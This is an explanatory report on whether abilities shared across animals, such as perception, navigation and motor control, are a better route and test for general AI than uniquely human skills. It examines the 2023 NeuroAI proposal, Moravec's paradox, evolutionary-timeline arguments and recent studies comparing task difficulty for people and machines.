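# Why capabilities shared across animals may be a better guide to general AI than uniquely human skills

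## The proposal and what it asks of AI

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly tried to reproduce skills that people are proud of, first chess, then Go, and later writing and conversation. The public has judged the field by these achievements. A number of neuroscientists and AI researchers think the field should instead aim for abilities that people share with mice, such as recognising objects, finding the way home, controlling a body and learning from a little experience. They argue that a machine with these abilities would be closer to general intelligence than one that plays games or talks well. The best-known statement of this view dates from 2023.

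By December 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while no robot could do everything that a mouse or a small child does with its body. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing that year, the robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. Yet no robot can reliably do a whole load of laundry, from carrying the basket to ironing, as Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University points out in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026). Unlike a running track, a shirt changes shape whenever someone lifts a corner. Robots have made progress on parts of the job. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a French machine that folded towels for 18 hours in an industrial laundry with a 99.5 percent success rate, at 68 percent of a human worker's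 pace. The machine did no other task, and all the towels were white.

Both sides of the argument cite the contrast between AI's skill at tasks such as mathematics and its weakness in abilities that humans share with other animals. One side takes it as evidence that AI has acquired only a small part of human ability, one that appeared late, and still lacks the older abilities that support it. The other side points out that machines do mathematics without ever having had a body, and concludes that AI doesn't need those older abilities.

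### The abilities and the machines

Four abilities come up throughout this report, and most animals have them in some form. Perception is using the senses to work out what is there, as when someone reaches into a bag and tells keys from coins by touch. Navigation is finding the way to a place that is out of sight, such as a car at the far end of a car park. Motor control is the timing and adjustment of muscles that lets someone carry a full cup of tea upstairs. A child who becomes wary of wasps after a single sting shows flexible learning. Researchers use "sensorimotor" for the loop in which sensing guides movement and each movement changes what the senses pick up next. The uniquely human skills, by contrast, are language, mathematics and playing board games, which only humans have, at least to a high degree.

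A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and that its developers then usually train further. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word works on the same principle at a much smaller scale. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring reward, as a dog learns that sitting gets it a biscuit. This learning produces a policy, a rule that turns what an agent senses into what it does. "Brake when the light is red" is a driver's policy. In AI, the rule is usually a neural network, which nobody can write out so simply.

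An embodied agent senses and acts through a body. A robot vacuum cleaner is one, and so is a simulated rat in a physics program, since the usual definition includes simulated bodies. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), the report of an August 2025 workshop, adds that the agent must interact with its surroundings in a feedback loop and keep its identity over time. A chatbot that describes a photograph does not qualify, because nothing it does changes what the camera records next.

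### The proposal of 2023

Most of the debate refers to a short article in *Nature Communications*, *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023). It argues for a research programme and the money to run it, and reports no new experiment. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, wrote the first draft after a conference there in 2020, and 26 others signed it. Many of them study animal brains, but they also include Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of the founders of modern neural-network research, and Matthew Botvinick and Timothy Lillicrap of Google DeepMind. The journal received the manuscript in September 2022, some weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the article's remarks on language models concern GPT-3-era systems.

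They credit much of AI's success to "NeuroAI", their name for research that applies findings about nervous systems to AI. Image-recognition networks grew out of studies of the cat's visual cortex, and reinforcement learning grew out of studies of how animals learn. But Zador later told Middlebrooks (2024), in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, that the transformer, the network design behind language models, is almost a counterexample to this pattern, because it resembles very little that Zador expects to find in a brain.

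Zador and colleagues point out that programs could beat anyone at chess, but no effective system could walk to the shelf, take down the chess set, lay out the pieces and move them during a game. Nor could any build a nest or forage for berries. Programs that outplayed people at the video game *Breakout* could fail when someone altered the rules slightly or changed a few pixels. Zador and colleagues attribute this brittleness to the programs learning a direct mapping from pixels to actions, which need not involve any understanding of the objects in the game.

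The central argument is that adaptability, flexibility and the ability to generalise from a few observations are the basic ingredients of intelligence, and that animals' sensorimotor circuits already contain them in some form. Those circuits have evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Zador and colleagues quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, known for the paradox that adult reasoning is easy for machines but a one-year-old's perception and movement are hard, who called abstract thought "a new trick" that works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. From this they conclude that matching animals' perceptual and motor abilities would be "the bulk of the work in developing general AI", and that the remaining step to human-level intelligence would be considerably smaller.

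That conclusion is important, but it requires two assumptions beyond the premises. The first is that how long an ability took to evolve is a fair guide to how much effort engineers will need to build it. The second is that abstract thought in a machine would have to rest on the same foundation as it does in people. Moravec asserts the second, at least for humans, but the article gives no separate argument for the first.

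Almost all animals share many core sensorimotor skills, and animals can quickly evolve new ones when they enter new environments. Zador and colleagues infer that once an AI system faithfully reproduces the behaviour of one species, adapting it to others, "even to humans", may be straightforward, though they present this only as a possibility.

Starting with shared abilities is also practical, because neuroscientists know rats, mice and monkeys best and can study them in ways that they cannot study people. They can record from several regions of a mouse's brain at once while the animal moves about, film its limbs in three dimensions, and map the wiring of a piece of its visual cortex. In humans, electrodes inside the brain are mostly limited to patients who need them for medical reasons, and uniquely human skills such as algebra cannot be studied in laboratory animals. Researchers therefore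 have far more detailed data on shared abilities than on uniquely human ones. This is a sensible reason to start with the shared abilities, but it does not show how far they are from general AI, and it also suits authors who already work on those animals.

Energy use is also part of the case. Training GPT-3 took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts and would need roughly 5,700 years to use as much. This comparison leaves out the energy used in evolving the brain. It would justify studying efficient brains even if everything else in the article were wrong.

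### Two claims

The article combines two claims that are worth separating. The claim about building AI is that it should reach animal-level abilities first, because the step from there to human-level intelligence is small. The claim about testing AI is that abilities shared across animals are a better test than games or language of how general a machine's intelligence is.

Zador and colleagues reach the second claim by criticising the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. They object that this does not test the ability to perceive and handle the physical world. They propose an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes when its behaviour cannot be distinguished from that of the living animal. Their description of the test differs slightly between the abstract and the body. In the abstract, it "shifts the focus" away from games and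 language, which is close to the testing claim. In the body, it is an "expanded" test that includes sensorimotor skills, which would keep conversation as one part of the test.

They also held that language models struggle with physical common sense because they have no experience of the world. Zador has since softened this view. He told Middlebrooks that until the week ChatGPT came out, he was insisting to people at Google and DeepMind that no language model would be any good without such experience. An early version still had trouble when he asked what was wrong with making shoelaces out of uncooked spaghetti, but GPT-4 explained the problem at length. That removes one argument for the testing claim, but another remains, because a machine's explanation of shoelaces does not show whether it could tie one.

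The building claim could be true even if the testing claim is false. Suppose engineers build a robot mouse that forages, nests and avoids cats as well as a real mouse, and that with a few more years' work the same design learns to talk and do algebra. That would make the building claim true. But another firm might match the robot on every mouse task with a bundle of separate programs, one for nests and another for cats, none of which could learn anything else. A high score on mouse tasks would then be poor evidence of generality, so the testing claim would be false.

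Suppose instead that general AI grows out of language models, and that giving it a body is a small final step. The building claim would then be false. But mouse tasks might still have been the best test, if the models had been passing written exams by recalling similar questions and only unfamiliar physical situations showed what they could work out for themselves.

The participants in the 2025 workshop go further than the building claim and hypothesise that a body is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. The building claim could still be true if someone found a route to general intelligence without bodies, provided that route was longer.

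Whether a system counts as general AI also depends on what "general" means. In a statement printed by Fellous and colleagues, the computer scientist Christopher Kanan writes that in the 2000s "artificial general intelligence" meant a machine with a humanlike ability to learn new tasks and carry knowledge from one domain to another. By the 2020s it had come to mean a system that does most economically valuable work. The 2023 article's goal of agents that match human capabilities is closer to the older sense. Software that took over most office jobs without handling any physical objects might meet the newer definition but would still fall short of that goal.

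### What "500 million years" refers to

According to the 2023 abstract, we inherited these abilities from "over 500 million years of evolution", a round figure for the time since animals with brains began to use their senses to guide their movements. Bennett (2021), in *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, starts earlier, about 600 million years ago, with the first bilaterians, animals that have a left and a right side. The other prehistoric dates below, except those for language, are standard textbook dates.

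| Event | Approximate date | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| First brains, in small worm-like animals | 600 million years ago | Uncertain by tens of millions of years; brains rarely fossilise |
| Oldest fossil eyes | 520 million years ago | Firm as a minimum; simpler eyes are probably older |
| First vertebrates | 520 million years ago | Firm as a minimum |
| First mammals | 200–225 million years ago | Depends on which fossils count as mammals |
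| First primates | 55–80 million years ago | Uncertain; genetic estimates are older than the clear fossils |
| Split between the human and chimpanzee lines | 6–7 million years ago | Uncertain; estimates run from about 5 to 10 million |
| Language | 100,000 to 1 million years ago | Very uncertain; speech leaves no fossils |
| Writing | 5,300 years ago | Firm |
| Chess | 1,400–1,500 years ago | Fairly firm for the early Indian game |

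Researchers disagree about when language began, even those who signed the same article. Terrence Sejnowski, one of Zador's co-authors, puts its origin at around 100,000 years ago, while Zador allows anything from a couple of hundred thousand years to a million. By any of these estimates, language takes up well under one percent of the whole period, so the argument from age does not depend on which is right.

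The abstract describes these abilities as shared with *all* animals, and the body of the article describes them as shared with *almost* all. The second is right, since a sea anemone, for example, mostly waits for food to drift into its tentacles. A tiny roundworm, by contrast, will cross an unpleasant copper barrier only if the smell of food is strong enough. Bennett takes this trade-off as a sign of how early this kind of decision arose.

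Animals can also share an ability without having inherited it from a shared ancestor. Zador often cites the dexterity of animals "from ants to octopuses", but the last common ancestor of an octopus and a mouse was probably a simple worm-like creature with neither arms nor paws, and each lineage evolved its own way of handling objects. Bennett warns that such independent evolution is the norm, and gives the example of memory for particular events, which seems to have arisen separately in birds, in mammals and in the group that includes octopuses. Repeated evolution suggests that an ability is widely useful, but makes it less likely that there is one ancient mechanism to copy.

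### How chess and conversation became the targets

Conversation became a test for AI through Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. He chose typed messages to draw "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities". He saw no point in penalising a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet and a chess problem, so chess was part of the conversation test from the start.

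Zador and colleagues think the Turing test reflects an implicit belief that language is the pinnacle of human intelligence. Turing gave more modest reasons for using written questions, which can cover almost any subject and keep physical traits from affecting the result. He also granted that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail the test for that reason, so passing was meant to be sufficient but not necessary to show that a machine could think. *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), by a robotics group at Brown University, rejects the claim that passing is sufficient. It accepts that language models have, by many measures, passed the test, but compares them to very sophisticated calculators for words.

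Chess was a target even earlier. Turing and David Champernowne's program Turochamp dates from 1948, according to the chronology in the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*. Chess suited early computers because its rules are exact, its result is indisputable, and a program can play it without eyes or hands. As Zador told Middlebrooks, the pioneers expected chess to be hard and controlling an arm to pick up a chess piece to be easy, and by the early 1960s it was obvious that they had been wrong. The field kept working on board games anyway. IBM beat the world chess champion in 1997, and DeepMind beat a leading Go professional in 2016.

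Rodney Brooks was an early dissenter. In the 1980s he began building robots modelled on insects at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One of them, Herbert, wandered through offices collecting empty drink cans. It had no internal map and kept nothing in memory for longer than two seconds, but fifteen simple behaviours running together made it look purposeful. Brooks set out the case in his 1990 paper *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, which the Brown group's title echoes. In the 1990s he tried to go from insects to people with Cog, a humanoid robot meant to pick up common sense from its own experience. Work on Cog had stopped by 2003. Its failure is an early case of someone attempting the second step and not finding it small. It does not refute the building claim, because the hardware of the time was weak and the insect stage was hardly complete.

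## Whether evolutionary age shows how hard an ability is

The building claim relies on evolutionary time as a guide to engineering effort, an idea that Zador and colleagues took from Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it was easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests and at checkers than to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Most people now repeat a broader version of this paradox, in which whatever humans find hard is easy for AI and vice versa. Some objections apply only to the broader version, because it covers every task rather than the few abilities Moravec named.

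Moravec used evolution to explain the observation. The sensory and motor parts of the human brain contain "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world", while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People see and move so well that they don't notice how difficult both are. Reasoning feels hard because humans have not yet mastered it, and Moravec thought it "not all that intrinsically difficult".

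Brooks (1990) reached the same conclusion from a timeline in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*. He dated single cells to 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates to 550 million, mammals to 250 million, the immediate predecessors of the great apes to 18 million and writing to less than 5,000. He argued that most of this time went into developing the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce. He concluded that language, expert knowledge and reason must be "rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available".

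Written out in full, the inference has five steps:

1. Evolution worked on sensing and moving for more than 500 million years.
2. Abstract reasoning appeared only in the last 100,000 years or so.
3. The longer evolution took over an ability, the harder that ability was to produce.
4. Reasoning was therefore a small addition to what animals already had.
5. Engineers find the same things hard that evolution did, so reasoning is the easier part for them too.

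Abstract thought, at 100,000 years old, occupies the last 0.02 percent of the 500 million years. The human and chimpanzee lines split about 6.5 million years ago, which is 1.3 percent of the period and about 260,000 generations at 25 years each. The last 100,000 years contain only 4,000 generations. Natural selection mostly works by small inherited changes, so a reasonable guess is that the differences between people and chimpanzees do not consist of thousands of new mechanisms built from scratch. Concluding from this that reasoning is easy to engineer requires several further assumptions.

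### What the inference assumes

Using evolutionary age to measure difficulty assumes that selection pushed steadily in the same direction, so that twice the time means twice the work. But Moravec (1980) himself reports, in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, that brain size changed little through the amphibian and reptile stages and then grew sharply with the mammals. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that better information processing uses energy and slows maturation, so even an environment that rewards cleverness may not select for it. Much of evolution also went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites.

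An ability can also appear late because something else had to evolve first. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018) describes twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that Richard Lenski's laboratory has kept growing for over 60,000 generations on a little glucose. The liquid also contains about twelve times as much citrate, a potential food that these bacteria cannot use when oxygen is present. For some 31,000 generations none of the populations used it, and then one did. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* traces the change partly to a mutation that switched on a transporter the bacteria already had. Earlier in that population's history, using citrate would have harmed the cells. It became slightly beneficial only after they had adapted to feeding on acetate, which other cells released as waste. The 31,000-generation delay is therefore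 a poor measure of how large the final change was.

Other abilities come late because nothing favoured them earlier. Most mammals stop digesting milk sugar after weaning, and so did most people until some populations began to keep cattle. The ability to digest it in adulthood then spread within about 10,000 years. It came late because adults had previously had no milk to drink, not because it was hard to evolve. Chess and algebra are more extreme cases, because they are cultural inventions that people learn with brains selected for other purposes. The date of their invention doesn't show how long natural selection would have needed to produce them.

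A late evolutionary change can also be small because it reuses older machinery. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers altered the genetic controls of eye development in fruit flies, and fairly complete eye-like structures grew on the flies' wings. The change reused the flies' existing process for growing eyes. If human reasoning arose through this kind of reuse, it was a small step for an ape, but that doesn't show how large a step it would be for a machine without the abilities the ape already had. Brooks includes this condition when he says that reason is simple once the rest is available.

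The inference also treats elapsed time as a measure of search effort. But evolution searches by testing individuals, and their number varies enormously. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before farming at under ten million. Over 260,000 generations, that makes at most 2.6 trillion individuals, whereas about ten million trillion insects are alive at any one moment. Human thought therefore took even less search when measured by individuals than when measured by time, which strengthens Moravec's argument. Measuring by time, however, creates a problem for Brooks. By his own dates, about 84 percent of the history of life had passed before the first vertebrate appeared. If time measured difficulty, the hardest part of building a mind would be the chemistry of single cells, which engineers don't need to reproduce because computers run on electricity.

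John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had already made this objection in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), where he observed that evolution apparently spent most of its time at the lower levels, perhaps even on organisms without sex. Anyone who uses the timeline must therefore decide on other grounds which stretches of it engineers can skip. Brooks considered the possibility that symbols were the key invention, since evolution sped up once they appeared, and that AI researchers could start there and "sidestep the early morass". He rejected it because mobile robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own. That was good evidence about how to build a mobile robot in 1990, but it did not show that a machine needs to move around before it can reason.

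The last assumption is that abilities that are hard to evolve are also hard to engineer. McCarthy denied this too, on the ground that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". An engineer can borrow a part from an unrelated machine, or throw away a design and start again. Another example, from Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), is that each animal has to learn for itself, while a factory can copy what one robot has learned into thousands of others. A skill that needs a lot of training can therefore be harder for a species to acquire than for a manufacturer to build into its robots.

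### Two better versions of the argument

Moravec's explanation survives some of these objections if the 500 million years are a measure of how good animals have become, and not of how hard it was to get started. The first eyes were poor, and selection went on improving them. On this reading, human vision is harder for a machine to match than human arithmetic because vision was refined by selection and arithmetic was not. It would also mean that AI can beat mathematicians because people are not very good at mathematics by any absolute standard.

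It is hard to measure this refinement without relying on an ability's evolutionary age. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), a study of the US labour market, uses differences between people instead. If selection has optimised an ability for a long time, nearly everyone should be good at it, so people should differ little at gripping a cup and a great deal at calculus. The measure is ingenious but rough, because people also differ little at tic-tac-toe, which humans did not evolve to play, and schooling accounts for much of the variation in calculus.

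Moravec's 1998 article uses computing power to estimate how hard an ability is instead. The human retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. Moravec rated people's general-purpose calculation at less than one instruction a second. This explains why a cheap calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, while machine vision needed far larger computers.

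Some reasoning does take a lot of computation, however. Moravec estimated that Deep Blue, IBM's winning chess machine, did the equivalent of three trillion instructions a second when it played chess, about 3,000 times his figure for the retina.

### Why observers always find that intelligence evolved

A further problem would remain even if all the assumptions about time were true. Whether intelligence evolves on nearly every planet with life or needs so much luck that only one in a vast number produces it, anyone who asks how likely it is to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect, and it is like judging the odds of a lottery by interviewing only the winners.

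How much the effect matters depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss that puts ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. You wake up in one of the first ten rooms. Under the "self-sampling assumption", you reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only one person in a hundred is after tails, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. Under the "self-indication assumption", your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more people in them. That makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see the room number, so the two factors cancel and the odds are even.

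The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because more observers would then exist. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence. The assumption also gives little help to Moravec, whose argument depends on reasoning being easier than sensing, because it suggests that the whole path from cells to people is easy without ranking the steps by difficulty. Under the self-sampling assumption, the mere fact that people evolved is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

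The selection effect especially weakens the argument from short times, because a step that was completed quickly in a successful case may still have been hard. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson. People have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and you hear only about those who succeed. The locks take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In one success, the times were about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks stand out, but the other three look alike, although one of them is a hundred times as hard as another. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would appear to take a fifth or a third of an hour, because anyone who took longer ran out of time.

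The same model does limit how many lucky steps there can have been. A "hard step" is one that would normally take longer than the whole period in which Earth can support life. In histories where all the hard steps happen in time, the gaps between them are on average about as long as the habitable time left after the last one, which for Earth is roughly a billion years. Two hard steps within the last six million years would be a great coincidence, so Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one has occurred since the split from chimpanzees. If there was one, the origin of language or abstract thought is an obvious candidate. The 0.02 percent is therefore equally compatible with a simple change and with a single, extremely lucky step.

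### What octopuses and crows add

The selection effect does not apply to intelligence in other branches of the evolutionary tree, because observers only have to find it among their own ancestors. The worm-like common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. The crow and human lineages separated about 300 million years ago. Yet octopuses and crows both learn, remember and use tools. Shulman and Bostrom cite Betty, a crow that, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Moravec's 1980 text describes an octopus that wrapped several arms around a corked fishbowl and one around the cork, pulled the cork out, and ate the lobster inside.

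These cases make it unlikely that getting from simple nervous systems to flexible learning takes extraordinary luck. But an ability can evolve more than once and still be uncommon. In *A Multi-Trait Embodied Framework for the Evolution of Brains and Cognition*, Coombs and Trestman compared 35 traits across 17 animal lineages and found complex brains and cognition in only three.

Good eyes, skilled movement and flexible learning evolved several times, while human-level reasoning evolved once. The most natural conclusion seems to be that the ancient abilities were easier for evolution, which is the reverse of what the timeline suggests, but neither Moravec nor Brooks draws it. Shulman and Bostrom give a reason to be cautious about this count: the first species to reach human-level intelligence may prevent any other from doing so, and people have occupied that niche and caused mass extinctions.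 All these animals also inherited their nerve cells from a common source, whose origin could have required great luck. In slides for a talk, hosted by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Shulman leaves three possibilities open: human intelligence may be an easy continuation of animal intelligence, it may be a hard step beyond it, or the common ancestor may by luck have had a brain plan that was unusually easy to extend. The building claim fits only if the step beyond animals was easy.

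### Narayanan's four boxes

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan attacks the paradox itself. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay that Narayanan published in January 2026, objects that nobody has ever tested it. A test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. The result would depend on the sample, and Narayanan thinks that AI researchers sample very selectively. With Narayanan's examples, the possible tasks fall into four boxes:

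| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Picking hit songs; predicting stock prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

Narayanan concludes that Moravec's paradox, the claim that tasks easy for people are hard for AI and vice versa, describes what the field finds worth working on and has no predictive power. Programmers solve thousands of tasks that are easy for both, such as judging brightness, without anyone writing a paper about them. Few serious researchers work on tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs, because they see little prospect of success. Soccer, which is easier for people, attracts researchers because people show that it can be done, and web search, which is easier for AI, attracts money because it saves people so much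 work. If each of these four groups contained 100 tasks, the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI would be zero. Without the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, the remaining 200 would show a perfect negative correlation.

In the essay, Narayanan includes thousands of "NP-complete" problems, such as drawing up a large timetable without clashes, among the tasks that will probably always be hard for AI. These examples are weaker than the rest because NP-completeness describes how hard the worst cases become as problems grow, and computers already solve many everyday cases far better than people do.

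The best reply is that Moravec's original observation compared a one-year-old's seeing and moving with an adult's checkers and test scores, not all possible tasks. Adding stock prices to the sample doesn't change that comparison. The evolutionary explanation also covers only abilities that evolved, and no animal evolved to predict stock prices. A weaker general claim survives too. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) says only that difficulty for humans correlates weakly, at best, with difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but couldn't outline every cat in a photograph until the 2010s. This gives engineers enough reason to allow that a task people find effortless may be hard to automate, but not enough to predict that it will be.

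The reply does not make evolutionary age a good measure of difficulty, however, because Narayanan's first box contains a counterexample. Telling light from dark is among the oldest animal abilities, yet a light meter costs a few dollars. A defender of the measure would have to say that the ability is old but simple. That is surely right, but it means that something other than age explains why the ability is easy to build.

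### Comparisons of human and machine difficulty

Several studies from 2026 come close to the plot that Narayanan asks for, though only for limited sets of tasks. *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared how difficult individual puzzles were for people and for three AI models, using five kinds of puzzle that included mazes, Sudoku and Minesweeper. Averaged over the five kinds, the correlation with people was 0.59 for GPT, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.72 for Claude. Correlations between the models were 0.60 to 0.72, so the models resembled people about as much as they resembled each other. GPT's correlation with people was 0.85 on a puzzle about placing rooks but only 0.17 on Sudoku, so the averages hide large differences between kinds of puzzle.

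*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on long computer tasks. A task counted as hard for the agents if five models averaged under 0.3 out of 1 on it. By that measure, the agents had difficulty with 76.3 percent of the tasks expected to be hard for people, 57.4 percent of the medium ones and 44.4 percent of the easy ones. The popular version of Moravec's paradox predicts the opposite trend. Still, many easy tasks were hard for the agents, and the kinds of difficulty were close to those Moravec would have expected. The short, routine tasks that the agents failed required precise timing between seeing and acting, or checking information across images and text.

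AI systems also fail at easy tasks that involve no movement. *CogToM* (2026) tests whether language models can work out what other people know, believe and feel. On most kinds of question, the models' accuracy roughly tracked how often two human experts agreed on the answer. On a few kinds, the experts always agreed but the models averaged below 30 percent, which the paper describes as Moravec's paradox. Agreement between two experts is a crude measure of how easy a question is, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

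Together, these results are evidence against the popular version but not the narrower one. Within one kind of task, the examples that are harder for people are mostly harder for machines too. We can't infer much from this about which kinds of task are harder, because ranking Sudoku puzzles by difficulty doesn't show whether Sudoku is harder than folding a shirt.

### What has happened to the essay's own claims

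Some of the claims about AI reasoning in Narayanan's essay have become outdated within a year. It calls superhuman AI reasoning "a myth", but that is no longer tenable for mathematics, given what AI systems have proved since. The essay also argues that a lack of common sense holds back AI reasoning, but language models now handle a good deal of everyday common sense in words, as Zador found with the spaghetti shoelaces.

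The mathematical results do not refute the essay's narrower claim that AI could not yet replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research. Someone trying to prove a conjecture already has a precise question, but a lawyer or scientist often has to work out which question to ask.

The essay's explanation of why open-ended fields are harder for AI is more useful than its conclusion about reasoning. Narayanan suggests that AI improves fastest where its answers can be checked immediately and in huge numbers. A computer can determine who won a chess game, but nothing can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately. Mathematics resembles chess in this respect because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. The breakthroughs in mathematics therefore contradict Narayanan's claim about superhuman reasoning but support the explanation of why open-ended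 fields are harder.

### The paradox as a forecast

Moravec also forecast when machines would match human abilities. In the 1998 article, Moravec compared these abilities to a landscape and advancing computers to a rising flood. Arithmetic and rote memory are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. At the pace of the time, Moravec expected the flood to cover the peaks within half a century, by about 2048. The table below compares the evolutionary age of six abilities with the dates when machines reached a high human level, though these dates depend on what counts as a high human level.

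| Ability | Evolutionary age | When machines reached a high human level |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Recent | 1997 |
| Recognising objects in images | Ancient | 2012–2015, on standard sets of photographs |
| Go | Recent | 2016 |
| Written conversation | Recent | 2022–2023 |
| Research mathematics | Recent | 2026, with an isolated success in 1996 |
| Household work by robots | Ancient, as far as seeing and handling objects go | Not yet, as of December 2026 |

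If age predicts difficulty, machines should have acquired each of the four recent abilities (chess, Go, conversation and research mathematics) before each of the two ancient ones (image recognition and household robotics), which makes eight predictions. All four about household robots are right so far. Of the four about image recognition, only the one about chess is right, because the other three abilities came later. The total is five out of eight, and guessing would get four on average. If mathematics is counted from 1996, when a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years, the total rises to six. Leaving out the robots instead lowers the original total to one out of four, so the forecast's reputation depends largely on robotics.

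Image recognition is the most damaging counterexample, because researchers used to cite computer vision as a standard example of the paradox. Narayanan points out that the breakthrough came around 2012 from neural networks running on graphics chips, and that the main scientific ideas behind it already existed when Moravec published *Mind Children*. People stopped citing vision once machines could do it, which makes the paradox look more reliable than it is.

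Moravec's hardware forecast was fairly accurate. In the article, he predicted that home computers would reach 100 trillion instructions a second before 2030, and a top graphics card now performs simple calculations at roughly that rate. This computing power did not make robots good at household tasks, so a lack of it cannot fully explain their difficulties.

The supply of examples and feedback explains the order in which AI gained abilities better than either evolutionary age or computing power does. Chess and Go programs can play themselves millions of times and always learn who won. Image recognition took off when researchers had over a million labelled photographs to train on, and language models learned from text that people had been putting online for decades. Nobody had collected comparable data on how hard fingers should press on a wet plate. This explanation also comes after the fact,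 but it accounts for vision, where evolutionary age leads to the wrong prediction, and it implies that robots could improve quickly if someone found a cheap way to collect the missing data.

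## Whether abstract thought depends on perception and movement

Even a perfect measure of difficulty would not be enough to support the building claim. Brooks thought reason was simple once an agent could sense and react, and Zador and colleagues expect only a small step from animal-level AI to human-level AI. Both assume that abstract thought runs on the machinery for perceiving and moving. If it does, engineers need to build that machinery first and can then reuse it for reasoning.

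People who say that thought depends on the body may mean any of three things. "Evolutionary dependence" means that the brain circuits for abstract thought developed out of circuits for perceiving and moving. "Individual dependence" means that each person's abstract thinking still uses those circuits, or needed them during childhood. "Universal dependence" means that nothing, including a machine, could think abstractly without similar abilities. Writing illustrates how the first two could hold without the third. It began with marks that accountants pressed into clay, and most children learn it by moving a pencil, but a computer can produce text without doing either.

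The claim that general AI should be built on perception and movement holds only if abstract thought depends on them in every kind of system, because AI systems neither evolved nor grew up. But most of the biological evidence is about evolution and people.

### From feeding to thinking

In *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement*, the neuroscientist Paul Cisek (2019) begins his account of evolution with how early animals found food. When an animal ran short of nutrients, it moved at random. Because food was patchy, moving usually brought the animal somewhere richer, which ended the shortage. A thermostat uses the same kind of control when it responds to cold by turning on the heating, which removes the cold. Neurons appeared about 750 to 800 million years ago in the outer layer of such animals, where the body meets the world. Cisek describes their later history as "the continuous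 extension of such control further and further into the world".

The hippocampus, which mammals use for navigation and memory, is an example. In early vertebrates, its forerunner drove long searches for food when there was little nearby. It learned how smells and landmarks changed as the animal moved, and at first animals used this learning only when they were hungry. Cisek suggests that animals later went on learning their surroundings when they weren't hungry, which gave them a map they could use later. Animals could also extend their control by influencing other animals. A monkey that can predict how a rival will react to a threatening posture can make the rival move without touching it.

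Cisek thinks abstract thought may continue this series, but leaves that step for later work. In *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates* (2022), Cisek fills in the sequence as far as primates and still calls it hypothetical. Cisek allows that human brains may have gained a separate system for step-by-step reasoning on top of the older loops, but argues in the 2019 article that this is unlikely, because a few million years is a short time for such a redesign after nearly a billion years of gradual elaboration. But as with Moravec's timeline, a short interval can't rule out a single lucky change.

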